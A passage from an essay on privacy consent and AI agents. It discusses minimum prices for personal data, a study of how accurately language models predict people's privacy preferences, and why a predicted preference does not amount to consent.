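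- Companies could offer people small discounts for their data. A bank might pay each customer a few dollars to track what she does in other apps, and end up with information worth far more than it paid. Pasquale and Carter suggest, as a starting point, a legal minimum of 66 per cent of the data's value.

A minimum price would also help with Rosa's problem, since the company could no longer take advantage of what Julia had already revealed. But someone would have to work out what one person's data are worth when most of the information is available elsewhere, and Pasquale and Carter expect companies to hire experts to argue that they are worth very little.

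A software agent that can only refuse terms is less dangerous than one that can also accept them. If it wrongly refuses, a user who would have gladly shared her data misses the chance, but she can usually opt in later. If it wrongly accepts, a model may be trained on her chats before she finds out. She could also be bound by the mistake, because American law already recognises contracts made by software agents even when no human has reviewed them.

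### Whether a predicted preference is consent

An agent of this kind has to predict what its user would say about requests she has never seen. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. It used 9,400 answers from 1,000 people in five published studies of privacy and AI, to questions such as how often they share personal identifiers with a chatbot. It had nine models predict each person's answers from what she had said about her experience with AI and her general attitude to privacy, and in some studies also from her age, sex and education.

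The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 per cent of the time. Giving the models information about people's experience and attitudes raised their average accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, to 38.6 per cent. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. People's stated attitudes to privacy were often a worse guide than their experience with AI, which Flemings and Annavaram attribute to the privacy paradox. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, and they may well be the first to use such agents.

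The test was strict because most questions had four or five possible answers, and a model that predicted "sometimes" for a person who had answered "often" got no credit. Random guessing among five answers would be right 20 per cent of the time. A model that only had to predict yes or no would score higher. Flemings and Annavaram also didn't show the models any of a person's earlier privacy decisions, which a personal agent could learn from. But people's privacy choices can depend on the order of a list, so even a very good agent might not predict them reliably.

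Suppose a model could perfectly predict whether people would agree to AI training on their chats. A company might then train on the chats of everyone who would have said yes, without asking them. Simmons explains why this would not be consent. He distinguishes an act that expresses a person's intention to consent from one that only shows she would have consented if asked. A neighbour who has lent out her ladder a hundred times would probably lend it again, but a man who takes it while she is away does so without her permission.

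The prediction may make the wrong less serious, since she would have agreed anyway. But the company still decides for her, and she loses the chance to decide differently than it predicted, to ask for something in return or to set conditions, as most of the Swiss donors did when they could. Kyi and colleagues add that a company needs a lot of personal data to make these predictions, and that users wouldn't know what it had inferred about them.

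A user's own agent is in a better position because she has asked it to act for her. If she tells it to refuse AI training wherever it can, its refusal has her authority, just as a lawyer's would. If she tells it to allow training for medical research, its acceptance of such a request could have her authority too. Her permission comes from the instruction, and predicting what she would want only helps the agent apply it. That permission is weaker for requests further from what she had in mind, and a careful agent would ask her about those.
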